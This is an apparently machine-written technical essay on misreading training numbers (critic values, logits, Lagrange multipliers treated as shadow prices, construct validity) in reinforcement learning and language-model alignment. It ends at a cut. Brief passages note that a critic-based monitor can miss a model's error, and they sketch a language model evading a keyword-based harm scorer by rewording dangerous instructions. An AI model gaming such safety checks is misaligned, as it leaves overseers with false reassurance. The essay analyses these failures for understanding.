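# Misreading optimization artifacts as meaningful quantities in AI training

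## What a training run computes and what makes a number meaningful

Training a neural network produces many numbers besides the network's final parameters, such as scores for possible outputs, predictions of future reward, weights on constraints, and measures of error. The training procedure needs each of them at some step. Engineers and researchers often also treat these numbers as facts about the world or the model. They read a score as a degree of confidence, a constraint weight as a price, or a reward as a measure of what people want. Some of these interpretations are sound, some hold only under conditions that nobody checked, and some are wrong.

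An *optimization artifact* is a number that a training procedure produces for use in training and whose value is not determined by the thing it supposedly measures. A *reading* is the claim that a learned number measures a particular thing. The same number can have a sound reading and an unsound one, so whether it is an artifact depends on the reading.

### Losses, gradients and rewards

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. To train a network, engineers choose a *loss*, which is a number computed from the network's outputs on a batch of examples. The loss falls as the outputs improve by some standard. For a language model, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next in the text. *Gradient descent* lowers the loss in steps.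 Each step computes the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and moves every parameter slightly downhill. For example, if the loss has one parameter and is L(θ) = (θ − 3)², the slope at θ = 5 is 4. With a step size of 0.1, the parameter moves to 4.6, then to 4.28, and so on towards 3. If two settings of a network's parameters give the same loss on every possible example, the loss gives no reason to choose one over the other.

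Reinforcement learning covers tasks where nobody supplies the right output but something scores the result. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the vocabulary with a thermostat. The *state* is the temperature of the room and the *action* is to turn the heater on or off. The *reward* is +1 whenever the temperature lies within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule, possibly a random one, that picks an action in each state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward, often with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

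G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterward. The *advantage* of an action is the difference between the two, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Reward, value and advantage can differ widely in the same state. Suppose a thermostat controls a cold room, and the reward at 60°F is 0 whatever the thermostat does. Turning the heater on leads to an expected return of 8, leaving it off leads to 6, and the current policy does each half the time. The value of the state is then 7, and the advantage is +1 for turning the heater on and −1 for leaving it off. A different policy would give the same state a different value. Beginners confuse these terms often enough that *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists "confusing reward with value"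 first among its practical pitfalls.

Training from human preferences applies these methods to language models. In Lambert's outline, developers first train the model on examples of instructions with good answers. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a single score. The loss for this network, called the Bradley-Terry loss, depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective". Recipes in 2026 add stages that reward answers for passing automatic checks of mathematics and code, and some merge several specialist models into one.

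### A number's job and its reading

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm for this last step, trains a second network alongside the policy. This *value network*, or critic, predicts V(s) for each state. Its job is narrower than measuring value, although its name and training target suggest that it does this.

The basic update in this family of algorithms takes the direction in parameter space that makes an action more likely and multiplies it by the return that followed. Returns are noisy, so the algorithm first subtracts a baseline b(s), and the critic supplies that baseline. On average, the subtraction changes nothing. Summed over the actions available in a state, its contribution is

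Σₐ π(a|s) · b(s) · ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) · ∇ Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0,

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. The probabilities always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero. Any baseline that depends only on the state therefore leaves the expected update untouched, including one that is badly wrong as a prediction. A good baseline reduces the noise. Versions of the algorithm that also use the critic's predictions for later states lose the guarantee, but even there the critic can help without being accurate.

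*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) tested critics, the learned value functions used as baselines to reduce noise in training, on simulated walking robots. The critics fitted their training target, even on held-out states, but that target came partly from their own earlier predictions. Compared with the returns the policy actually obtained, their estimates were off by about 50 percent. Yet agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward, so the critic was indispensable for reducing noise even though it measured expected return poorly. A more accurate value function, fitted on five million samples, reduced the noise considerably further.

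### What the loss fixes and what it leaves free

A network that chooses among several options first computes a raw score for each, called a *logit*. The *softmax function* turns logits z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

For the logits (2, 1, 0), the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. For the logits (102, 101, 100), every exponential is exp(100) times larger. This factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and the probabilities are exactly the same.

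An *invariance* is a change to a quantity that leaves the loss the same. For example, adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change any loss that depends only on the probabilities. A part of a number is *identified* if the training objective and the data determine it. Here the differences between logits are identified, because z₁ − z₂ equals log(p₁/p₂), but their absolute level is not. That level depends on the starting parameters and incidental details of the run, so a logit of 102 doesn't indicate greater confidence than a logit of 2. An engineer could fix the level by adding a rule, such as requiring the logits to sum to zero, which turns both (102, 101, 100) and (2, 1, 0) into (1, 0, −1). The level would then reflect the rule and still give no information about the options.

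More data does not remove this ambiguity. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied the problem for systems that infer a reward function from human behaviour or comparisons. Several reward functions often fit such data equally well, even when the data is infinite. The ambiguity is harmless for a given use exactly when any two reward functions that would generate the same data also give the same result for whatever someone wants to compute from them. Skalse and colleagues call an application's ability to work despite the ambiguity its *ambiguity tolerance*. For example, an unknown constant added to all the logits on one question does not change which option is most probable, but it can change how the top logit compares with the top logit on another question.

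The same paper proves that anything computed from an object inherits all of that object's invariances. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so no processing of those probabilities can recover the constant. Reward model scores have the same invariance, since adding a constant to all of them doesn't change any predicted preference.

### Four ways a reading fails

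The first way a reading can fail is lack of identification. This is the easiest failure to prove, because you only need to show that the number can change without changing the loss.

A second failure comes from *optimization that has not converged*. The objective determines the number's value, but training has not yet reached it. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) gives an example in which mini-batch size, a routine setting, determines whether this happens. The critic's number of gradient steps equals the number of passes over the data times the batch size divided by the mini-batch size. With 2,048 samples and ten passes, the critic gets 320 steps if the mini-batch size is 64, but only ten if each step uses the whole batch. In the paper's experiment on a simulated hopping robot, PPO with whole-batch updates failed to find a good policy, and the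 critic's estimates were poor. Lagrange multipliers, the weights that a constrained optimization puts on its constraints, have the same problem because they can be interpreted as prices only once the optimization has reached a solution.

A number can be converged and fully identified and still estimate something other than its name suggests, which has led to wrong decisions about people. US health systems used models to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The models predicted each patient's future cost of care, and the programmes treated that prediction as a measure of need. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses an analysis of one such model by Obermeyer and colleagues. People with poor access to care run up lower bills than equally sick people with good access. Black patients had much lower past costs than white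 patients with comparable needs, and they made up only 18 percent of the patients the model selected. Longer training or more billing records would have improved the prediction of cost but would not have corrected the error of treating cost as need.

The last failure is *a change of conditions* that makes a previously sound reading wrong. Value is defined relative to a policy, and training keeps changing the policy. In the cold room above, if the thermostat learns to always turn the heater on at 60°F, the value of that state rises from 7 to at least 8, and a critic that still outputs 7 is out of date. Inputs can also shift. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) found that the critics of language models made larger errors late in a chain of reasoning than early in it. It suggests that this is because early steps resemble the training data and later ones are more varied, but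 it did not test this explanation separately.

### Construct validity

The health-care case raises a question of what social scientists have long called *construct validity*. A *construct* is a concept that nobody can observe directly, such as need, intelligence or safety, and a measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures the construct it is named for. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree and that people support it with several kinds of evidence. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) lists six kinds from the psychologist Samuel Messick: the content of the measure, its theoretical basis, its internal structure, how well it carries over to other populations and settings, whether it predicts outside criteria, and what follows from using it. According to the book, machine learning practitioners mostly know only the test against outside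 criteria.

Predictive validity, as Jacobs and Wallach use the term, means that a measure should predict related facts that its designers did not build into it. This is a stronger test than good performance on unseen data, though the two are easy to confuse. A model of medical costs may predict the costs of new patients very well, but predicted cost failed the stronger test because Black and white patients with the same predicted cost were not equally healthy.

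*The Proxy Presumption* (2026) examines measures built from a language model's internal representations of text. It ties their construct validity to identification, which requires variation in the measure to come from the intended concept and not from topic, style or length. "Identification" has a broader meaning here than it did for logits. Even when an objective completely determines a number, two concepts may vary together in the data, and then we can't tell from the number which one it reflects.

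Successful training does not show that the quantities used in it are valid. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained language models on mathematics problems with PPO and tested the critic's predictions. From each intermediate step, they had the model finish the solution 256 times and used the share of correct endings as the step's true value. The critic looked well trained by the usual measure, with an explained variance (the share of the variation in outcomes that its predictions account for) between 0.7 and 0.9. Yet when the team sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the critic picked the best one at close to chance for most of the run. A likely reason is that a critic can reach a high explained variance by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, while ranking steps depends on small differences, since most single steps hardly change the chance of success. When the team replaced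 the critic with averages over nine sampled completions and changed nothing else, the models matched PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, ran a simpler test on newer models, checking whether the critic's estimate moves in the right direction as the reasoning advances. It did so 50.34 percent of the time at the first checkpoint they evaluated and 45.91 percent at the last. Their remedy, a critic that adds up a contribution from every token, raised average mathematics scores by 7.0 and 8.4 points on two models. In a separate test with the policy held fixed, however, the new critic got the direction right only 52.71 percent of the time, against 50.70 percent for a standard critic with the same loss. Noise in the reference values explains little of this, since the figures were still only 53.94 and 51.14 percent on the changes that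 stood out from the noise. The new critic thus raised scores substantially even though it judged single stretches of reasoning barely better than chance.

The difference matters most for *oversight*, the use of evidence about a model to decide whether to trust it, correct it or stop it. Training can tolerate a number that is wrong in most individual cases because errors average out over many updates, but an overseer usually has only one case to judge. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model solving an equation wrote the false statement that "The only solution is x=0". Its chance of reaching the right answer fell by 0.992, but the critic's output rose by 0.036, so anyone watching the critic for signs of trouble would have seen a slight improvement. The example shows only that such a mistake is possible, not that anyone has run a monitor this way.

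Even instruments designed for measurement often lack evidence of validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts, which found that 53.4 percent of the articles presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Alignment benchmarks often targeted concepts with disputed definitions, such as harmlessness. A logit or a critic's output has a weaker claim to validity than any of these benchmarks, because its designers chose it to make training work rather than to measure something.

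## Lagrange multipliers read as the price of safety

A robot rewarded for reaching its destination quickly will cut close to obstacles if nothing discourages it. To prevent this, developers can define a *cost*, such as the number of collisions per episode, and train the robot to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the expected cost below a limit. A common method subtracts a weight times the cost from the reward, and adjusts the weight, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, until the robot respects the limit. Economists have long interpreted such multipliers as prices. At the solution of a well-behaved problem, the multiplier is the price of safety, meaning the performance lost for each unit of harm avoided. But a training run can log a multiplier far from any such solution, where this interpretation may not hold.

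### From a cost limit to a price

Write J_R(π) for the expected return of a policy π and J_C(π) for its expected total cost. The problem is to maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where d is the limit. The *Lagrangian* combines the return and the constraint in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed λ, ordinary reinforcement learning can maximize L, because subtracting λ times the cost gives a new reward. Let g(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches. A policy within the limit has J_C(π) − d ≤ 0, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its return. So g(λ) is an upper bound on the best return within the limit for every λ. The *dual problem* is to find the multiplier λ* that minimizes this bound. *Strong duality* holds if the lowest bound equals the best return within the limit.

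Now let v(d) be the best return under the limit d, and suppose the developer changes the limit to d′. Every policy that respects the new limit satisfies

J_R(π) ≤ J_R(π) − λ*(J_C(π) − d′) = L(π, λ*) + λ*(d′ − d) ≤ v(d) + λ*(d′ − d).

The first inequality holds because the policy's cost is at most d′, and the last because strong duality makes v(d) the highest value of L at λ*. So if you plot the best return against the limit, the curve never rises above the line through the current point with slope λ*. Where the curve is smooth, the only such line is the tangent, so the multiplier equals the slope of the curve at that point. This slope is the extra return per unit of extra permitted cost, called the *shadow price* of the limit.

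A shadow price is accurate only for small changes in the limit. For example, suppose the best return under a limit d is 10√d. At d = 25 the return is 50 and the slope is 5/√25 = 1, so λ* = 1. Loosening the limit to 26 raises the return by 0.99, very close to the estimate of 1 from λ*. Loosening it from 25 to 36 raises the return by 10, while the estimate is 11 × 1 = 11.

The derivation assumes that training has found both the best policy and the best multiplier, that strong duality holds, and that the dual problem has only one solution. Strong duality can fail even in simple cases. Suppose a robot can take a safe route with return 0 and cost 0, or a fast route with return 10 and cost 10, and the cost limit is 5. If it must take the same route every time, its best return is 0. The bound g(λ) is the larger of 5λ and 10 − 5λ, which is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 5. A multiplier of 1 implies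 that raising the limit from 5 to 6 would add 1 to the best return, but it adds nothing. If the robot can instead choose randomly, taking each route half the time gives an average return of 5 at an average cost of 5. The bound is then exact, and raising the limit to 6 does add 1 to the best return.

Averaging over policies in this way works for constrained reinforcement learning in general. Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that strong duality holds for these problems, as Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) recount in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. However, the basic result is about the set of all policies, and a neural network of a given size can represent only some of them.

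A multiplier of zero is also easy to misread. If the best policy stays under the limit without any penalty, λ* is 0 and a looser limit would gain nothing, but the hazard can still be large.

### Buying and selling prices

A single multiplier cannot give the price when the dual problem has several solutions. Consider maximizing x subject to x ≤ a and x ≤ b, with a = b = 1. The answer is x = 1. The Lagrangian is x − λₐ(x − a) − λ_b(x − b), which has a finite maximum over x only if λₐ + λ_b = 1. Every nonnegative pair with that sum gives the same bound, 1, so (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all solve the dual problem. Raising a alone does not change the best x, because b still limits it to 1, while lowering a reduces the best x by 1 per unit. The best value, plotted against a, therefore has a kink at a = 1, where lines with many different slopes touch the curve without crossing it. If a solver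 prints (1, 0), the multiplier of 1 for a describes the effect of lowering a but not of raising it.

Operations researchers call this situation *degeneracy* and meet it in linear programming, the optimization of a linear objective under linear constraints, which businesses use to plan production. *Computing True Shadow Prices in Linear Programming* (Ho, 2000) describes the remedy of giving each constraint two prices. In a maximization problem, the buying price is the gain from raising the limit by one unit, and it equals the multiplier's smallest value across all dual solutions. The selling price is the loss from lowering the limit by one unit, and it equals the largest value. For a in the example, the buying price is 0 and the selling price is 1.

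Ho also worked through a planning problem with three minimum requirements and a lowest possible cost of 254. Two of the requirements determine the level of the same activity, so the solution is degenerate. Ignoring sign, the commercial program LINDO printed a price of 0 for the first requirement and 13.5 for the third. When Ho raised the first requirement by 0.1 and solved the problem again, the cost rose by 1.8, or 18 per unit, although the printed price was 0. Lowering the third by 0.1 saved nothing, although the printed price implied a saving of 1.35.

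Aucamp and Steinberg (1982) had already warned in *The Computation of Shadow Prices in Linear Programming* that major commercial packages, including IBM's, could mislead their users in this way. Koltai and Tatay (2011), in *A practical approach to sensitivity analysis in linear programming under degeneracy*, still found that most linear programming software gave misleading information about degenerate solutions. Rubin and Wagner (1990), in *Shadow Prices*, warned managers who build their own models that misinterpreted prices can lead to expensive mistakes, "especially unwarranted capital investments". For instance, a manager might see a price of 1 on machine capacity and buy another machine, but output would not rise if a shortage of labour was limiting it just as tightly. *The difference between the managerial and mathematical interpretation of sensitivity analysis results* (2000) also warns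 of considerable financial losses.

It is less clear how often this has happened. Dimény and Koltai (2020), in *Supporting Operations Management Decisions with LP Parametric Analyses Using AIMMS*, write that many papers demonstrate wrong management decisions based on such misreadings. They constructed their own example by lowering the second month's demand in a textbook production plan from 640 to 552 to make the solution degenerate. The solver then printed a shadow price of −24.18 for the first month's demand, which was correct only for a decrease in that demand. Examples like this and Ho's show that standard software output is easy to misread, but they do not document actual financial losses at a company.

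Even a unique multiplier doesn't predict the effect of larger changes to the constraint. Dimény and Koltai compare three small problems in which a constraint has the same value, 14.5, and the same multiplier, about 1.04. In all three, the multiplier stays the same until the constraint reaches 15. Beyond that, it falls to 1.00 in one problem and to 0.43 in another, while the third has no solution.

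Training with several safety limits can also produce degeneracy. If a limit on collisions and a limit on speed both stop a robot from going any faster, the training procedure may put all the weight on either one. A low multiplier on collisions would then not be evidence that tightening that limit would reduce performance only slightly.

### A running sum of violations

So far λ* has been the exact solution of the dual problem. Training procedures search for it gradually. The usual rule, after each round of training, is

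λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is a small step size. The multiplier rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy stays below it. As long as it remains above zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past violations.

Suppose η is 0.01, the multiplier starts at 0, and the policy's cost is 10 above the limit twice, then exactly at the limit, then 10 below it. The third column of the table shows the multiplier under the usual rule.

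| Round | Cost minus limit | Multiplier, usual rule | Multiplier with a proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | +10 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | −10 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The multiplier is still at its peak in round 3, when the policy has just met the limit. It is 0.1 both in round 1, when the policy is well over the limit, and in round 4, when the policy is well under it. If it had started at 1, as in the experiments of Spoor and colleagues, the same violations would have produced values of 1.1, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.1. The starting value stops affecting the multiplier only if the run converges.

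Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explained this behaviour with control theory. A rule that responds to the accumulated error is an *integral controller*, and such controllers tend to overshoot. If the violation rises and falls like a sine wave, its running sum lags it by a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees. Stooke and colleagues observed this lag while training a simulated four-legged robot, as the violation and the multiplier kept oscillating. They drew on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, which showed that the policy and the multiplier together behave like a weight on a spring. A violation changes how fast the policy is moving rather than moving it directly, so the policy is still moving when it reaches the limit and goes past it.

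They added two terms to the rule, one proportional to the current violation and one that responds when the cost is rising. Engineers call the combination a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller. The last column of the table adds a proportional term of 0.01 times the current violation. The multiplier now peaks in round 2, while the policy is still over the limit, and drops to zero as soon as the policy is well below it. On simulated robots that had to avoid hazards, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept returns high over a wide range of settings. A larger integral step also removed the oscillation, but returns fell because the multiplier swung between extremes.

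Stooke and colleagues treat the multiplier as a control input and note that values other than the standard method's may control the cost better. Both columns of the table come from the same violations, so they differ only because of the controller design. If a run settles at the limit, the violation is zero, the added terms vanish, and the remaining sum is the weight that holds the policy there. Under the conditions above, that weight is the shadow price.

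That point is hard to reach. Convergence proofs require the policy to adapt much faster than the multiplier, so that it stays close to the best response to the current penalty. In practice, each round moves the policy only part of the way toward that response. As Stooke and colleagues note, the multiplier can then drift away from λ* even if it starts there. If a run oscillates, the last logged multiplier depends mostly on when the run stopped.

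### Rescaling the reward, the cost and the gradient

The size of λ* depends on the units of reward and cost. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but multiplies λ* by 10. Multiplying the cost and its limit by 10 divides λ* by 10. Reward and cost points are usually arbitrary, unlike dollars and tonnes, so a multiplier of 5 in one project and 0.5 in another is no evidence that safety requires a greater sacrifice of performance in the first. Stooke and colleagues trained the same robot with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10, and found very different learning behaviour because each version needed a multiplier of a different size.

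Because a large multiplier makes the policy's updates dangerously large, the algorithm of Stooke and colleagues also divides the whole objective by 1 + λ. The reward then has weight 1/(1 + λ) and the cost has weight λ/(1 + λ). The best policy for a given λ stays the same, but a logged objective or cost weight no longer has its original scale. For example, if a chart shows the cost weight rising from 0.90 to 0.99, the multiplier has risen from 9 to 99.

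Stooke and colleagues also proposed a correction for differences in scale that removes the price from the multiplier altogether. It multiplies the cost gradient by β, the length of the reward gradient divided by the length of the cost gradient. Up to an overall factor, the policy then moves in the direction

∇J_R − λβ∇J_C,

so the quantity in the role of the price is now the product λβ. When the policy comes to rest, the two terms cancel. Their lengths must then be equal, which means that |∇J_R| = λβ|∇J_C| = λ|∇J_R|. Unless the reward gradient itself is zero, λ must equal 1. With exact gradients, every task that settles at its limit would thus end with the same multiplier, whether safety was cheap or expensive there. Noisy gradients make this only a tendency in practice, and Stooke and colleagues write that the scaling "encourages" a multiplier of 1. It does give the multiplier a fixed meaning,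 namely the relative influence of reward and cost on each update, and this makes the controller much easier to tune. Anyone who wants the price would have to record β as well.

### Measured trade-offs between return and cost

Spoor and colleagues measured how multipliers relate to returns and costs in eight simulated tasks. In four, a simple robot navigates around hazards, and in the other four, a walking or running robot must respect a speed limit. For each task they trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds per multiplier. They plotted average return against average cost to estimate the best achievable trade-off, called a *Pareto frontier*. The slope of this frontier estimates the shadow price directly, without relying on the value of any multiplier. This matters because all the runs used the gradient scaling just described, so their multipliers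 are not in units of return per unit of cost. The study comprised 2,480 training runs, including those for a comparison of update rules.

The frontiers had very different shapes. In a task where the robot circles inside a boundary, the frontier was steep below a cost of about 20 and almost flat above it. In a button-pressing task, the slope was roughly constant. For a one-legged hopping robot, the frontier was steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. The multiplier that met a given limit also varied with the task and the limit, so a multiplier that works in one setting can't be relied on in another.

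The hopping robot's curve cannot be the true frontier. An agent can mix two policies at random, as in the example of the two routes, so the best achievable return cannot start rising faster as the limit loosens. Either some runs failed to reach the best policies, or averaging over very different seeds distorted the curve. Spoor and colleagues suggest that smoothing caused another small irregularity in the same task. Even a careful estimate of the slope can therefore reflect how well training went as well as the trade-off between return and safety.

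Units are also a problem when comparing tasks. The speed-limited tasks generally had steeper frontiers, which Spoor and colleagues attribute to the different scales of return and cost. They nevertheless conclude that these tasks have a more restrictive constraint, which does not follow if the scales explain the difference. Returns are in the thousands in the speed-limited tasks and in the tens in the navigation tasks, and nobody has established how many points in one task are worth a point in the other.

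Spoor and colleagues then compared three ways of setting the multiplier for a chosen cost limit. They fixed it at the value the earlier runs suggested for that limit, updated it with the usual running-sum rule, or updated it with a PID controller. They ran the PID controller at a single setting, with the derivative term switched off. The table shows four of the sixteen comparisons, all with a cost limit of 25.

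| Task | Fixed multiplier: return / cost | Running sum: return / cost | PID: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling inside a boundary | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| Reaching a goal | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
| Hopping robot | 1,292 / 6.3 | 1,683 / 24.5 | 1,444 / 26.6 |
| Four-legged "ant" robot | −2,602 / 0.5 | 3,387 / 27.8 | 3,332 / 18.6 |

No method was best throughout. In the goal task, all three exceeded the limit on average. The fixed multiplier's value came from runs on the same task, so it should have brought the cost close to 25. In the circling task, however, the cost was 4.8, a gap that Spoor and colleagues attribute to smoothing in their estimate of the frontier. Results also varied greatly between seeds, so runs with the same task and multiplier ended at very different trade-offs. For a running robot with a limit of 400, a fixed multiplier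 gave an average cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428.

Imperfect training probably explains much of this variation, but even perfect training would not always remove it. Where the frontier is a straight line and the multiplier equals its slope, every point on the line maximizes the Lagrangian. The multiplier then does not determine how much cost the policy incurs, even though it is exactly the right trade-off rate.

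### Multipliers for individual states

A limit on total cost lets an agent be reckless at one moment if it is careful the rest of the time. Some researchers therefore impose a limit in every state, each with its own multiplier. Because there are infinitely many states, they train a neural network to output the multiplier λ(s) for any state s. Some researchers read λ(s) as a measure of how dangerous each state is.

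Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, use such a network for highway driving and write that its value "indicates the safety of the agent". They interpret zero as a safe state, a finite positive value as a state on the boundary, and an infinite value as an unsafe state. In practice, they treat any value above a chosen threshold as infinite. This interpretation comes from the conditions for an optimum, under which a multiplier can be positive only where the constraint binds. Where no policy can satisfy the constraint, the updates raise the multiplier forever.

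In light traffic, Fischer and colleagues' motion planner crashed or left the road in 21.5 percent of simulated episodes, compared with 30.8 percent for the learned policy alone and 62.5 percent for a conventional planner. These results support the planner as a whole, but they did not report whether high multipliers preceded the crashes, so the interpretation of the multiplier remains untested.

Even a perfectly trained multiplier would measure how much reward the agent could gain if the constraint in a given state were slightly looser, not how dangerous that state is. For example, two cliffs could be equally high while only the first has a large reward just beyond its edge. The constraint binds at the first cliff because the agent could gain reward by going too close, so the multiplier there is positive. At the second cliff, the agent gains nothing by approaching the edge, so the multiplier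 is zero. If the developers later move the reward to the second cliff, that cliff becomes just as dangerous as the first was, but its old multiplier is still zero.

Multiplier networks introduce errors of their own. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a multiplier network can wrongly penalize safe regions near hazards because it generalizes from each state to its neighbours. Also, as the policy changes, it visits different states, and training on those can erase correct penalties for states that are still hazardous. Someone who used the network as a monitor could thus get both false alarms and false reassurance. The paper illustrates the first problem with maps of the multiplier in a navigation task. At high speeds, an earlier type of network gave high values to nearly the whole area, including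 open ground.

Their alternative trains the network to match an explicit target,

max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)),

where F(s) is the expected future cost from the state and ρ is a penalty strength. In their experiments this reduced oscillation and gave a better balance of return and safety than the methods they compared it with. The new maps are also more plausible. As the robot's speed increases, the multiplier rises around the obstacles, where the robot needs more room to brake.

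Zhang and colleagues call these multipliers "well-calibrated", but their evidence is how the maps look in two tasks. They do not compare the values with how often violations followed. The values inside the obstacles are also doubtful, because the robot is already violating the constraint there. F(s) is therefore positive whatever the robot does next, and every update raises the target further. Any finite value there partly reflects how long training lasted. The map may still rank states usefully, since the multiplier grows more slowly where the robot will soon leave the obstacle, but the numbers have no fixed meaning as levels of risk.

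### Language models with separate reward and cost models

Language model developers face a similar trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) trains one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is. It then trains the language model to maximize the expected helpfulness score r, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, while keeping the expected harm score c below a budget τ. Adjusting the multiplier alongside the language model with the running-sum rule brings back the problems of lag and incomplete convergence.

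The price reading has a much stronger basis when developers solve the dual problem directly. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. Their method leaves the language model unchanged and uses the scores to choose among its outputs. For a fixed multiplier, the best policy has an exact formula:

π_λ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β).

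Here π_ref is the original model, x is the prompt, y is the response, and β is now the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_ref. The policy needs no training, so the only unknown is λ, a single number. The slope of the dual function is the budget minus the expected harm score under π_λ. That score never rises as λ increases, so a binary search finds the λ at which it equals the budget.

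All three conditions for reading the multiplier as a price can hold here. The search reaches the optimum, and strong duality holds if some policy stays strictly below the budget. The solution is unique if the harm scores of possible responses vary under π_λ, because the dual function is then strictly curved. Chittepu and colleagues accordingly call the multiplier a shadow price for harmfulness.

A small example shows what this price includes. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, one with a helpfulness score of 2 and a harm score of 1, the other with scores of 1 and 0, and the original model gives each half the time. With β = 1 and a harm budget of 0.25, the trained model may give the first response a quarter of the time, so the odds must be 1 to 3. The formula makes the odds exp(1 − λ), which gives λ* = 1 + log 3, or about 2.10. Only 1 of this 2.10 is lost helpfulness, the difference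 between the two helpfulness scores. The other 1.10 comes from the penalty for moving away from the original model. The shadow price is correct for the whole objective, but it overstates how much helpfulness is lost per unit of harm avoided.

The guarantee also has practical limits. Developers estimate λ* from a small set of prompts, and the right value may be different for the prompts that users send. The search runs from 0 to a preset maximum. If no policy can meet the budget, it returns that maximum, which is a setting and not a measured tradeoff. Chittepu and colleagues describe the multiplier as a heuristic for methods that steer a model token by token. They claim an exact interpretation for methods that score complete responses, such as generating several and keeping the one with the best combined score. But picking the best of several samples doesn't sample from the distribution in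 the formula above, so the expected harm score may still exceed the budget.

### What the cost leaves out

Every result in this section takes the cost as given. The multiplier weighs the return against the output of the cost function or cost model, and the calculation does not check whether that output measures harm. Errors in learned reward and cost scores therefore carry over into the multiplier.

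If a cost model detects dangerous instructions only by certain words, a language model could learn to give the same instructions in other words, with almost no loss of helpfulness. The expected harm score would fall below the budget and the multiplier would fall towards zero. A developer who read the multiplier as the price of safety would conclude that the model had become safe with almost no loss of helpfulness. The multiplier would also be low if the model had really learned to be harmless while staying helpful, or if the budget was so generous that it hardly restricted anything. A high multiplier can mislead too. If the cost model scored all medical advice as harmful, the multiplier might be high because withholding useful answers greatly reduces helpfulness, even if most of those answers would have harmed nobody.

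The multiplier also depends on the cost limit, which somebody chose. Spoor and colleagues observe that developers often set this limit arbitrarily, without considering how restrictive it is. In the earlier example with a best return of 10√d, the multiplier is 1 at a limit of 25 and 5 at a limit of 1. We can't tell from either value which limit is acceptable, because that depends on how bad a unit of cost is for the people it affects, and their losses enter the calculation only through the cost and the limit.

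## Logits and token probabilities read as confidence

Every language model computes logits and token probabilities whenever it generates text. Developers use these numbers to decide which answers to show to users, which to withhold and which to send to a person for checking. In doing so, they often treat the probability a model assigns to a piece of text as the probability that the text is true.

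### From a logit to a true answer

When a language model answers a question, it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Only the differences between logits affect these probabilities. If an answer takes several tokens, its probability is the product of theirs, each computed given the question and the tokens before it. For example, if an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its probability is 0.36. Extra tokens can only lower the product, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead, which here is √0.36 = 0.6. This makes long and short answers easier to compare, but the geometric mean is not the probability of any event.

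People often mistake Sydney for Australia's capital, so a model that has learned from their writing may give "Sydney" a high probability, although the capital is Canberra. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) distinguish the randomness in a model's output, which comes from drawing tokens at random, from uncertainty about the correct answer, which is fixed. They use the term *sampling faithfulness* for the assumption that the randomness in the output measures this uncertainty, and they point out that much research on confidence makes the assumption tacitly.

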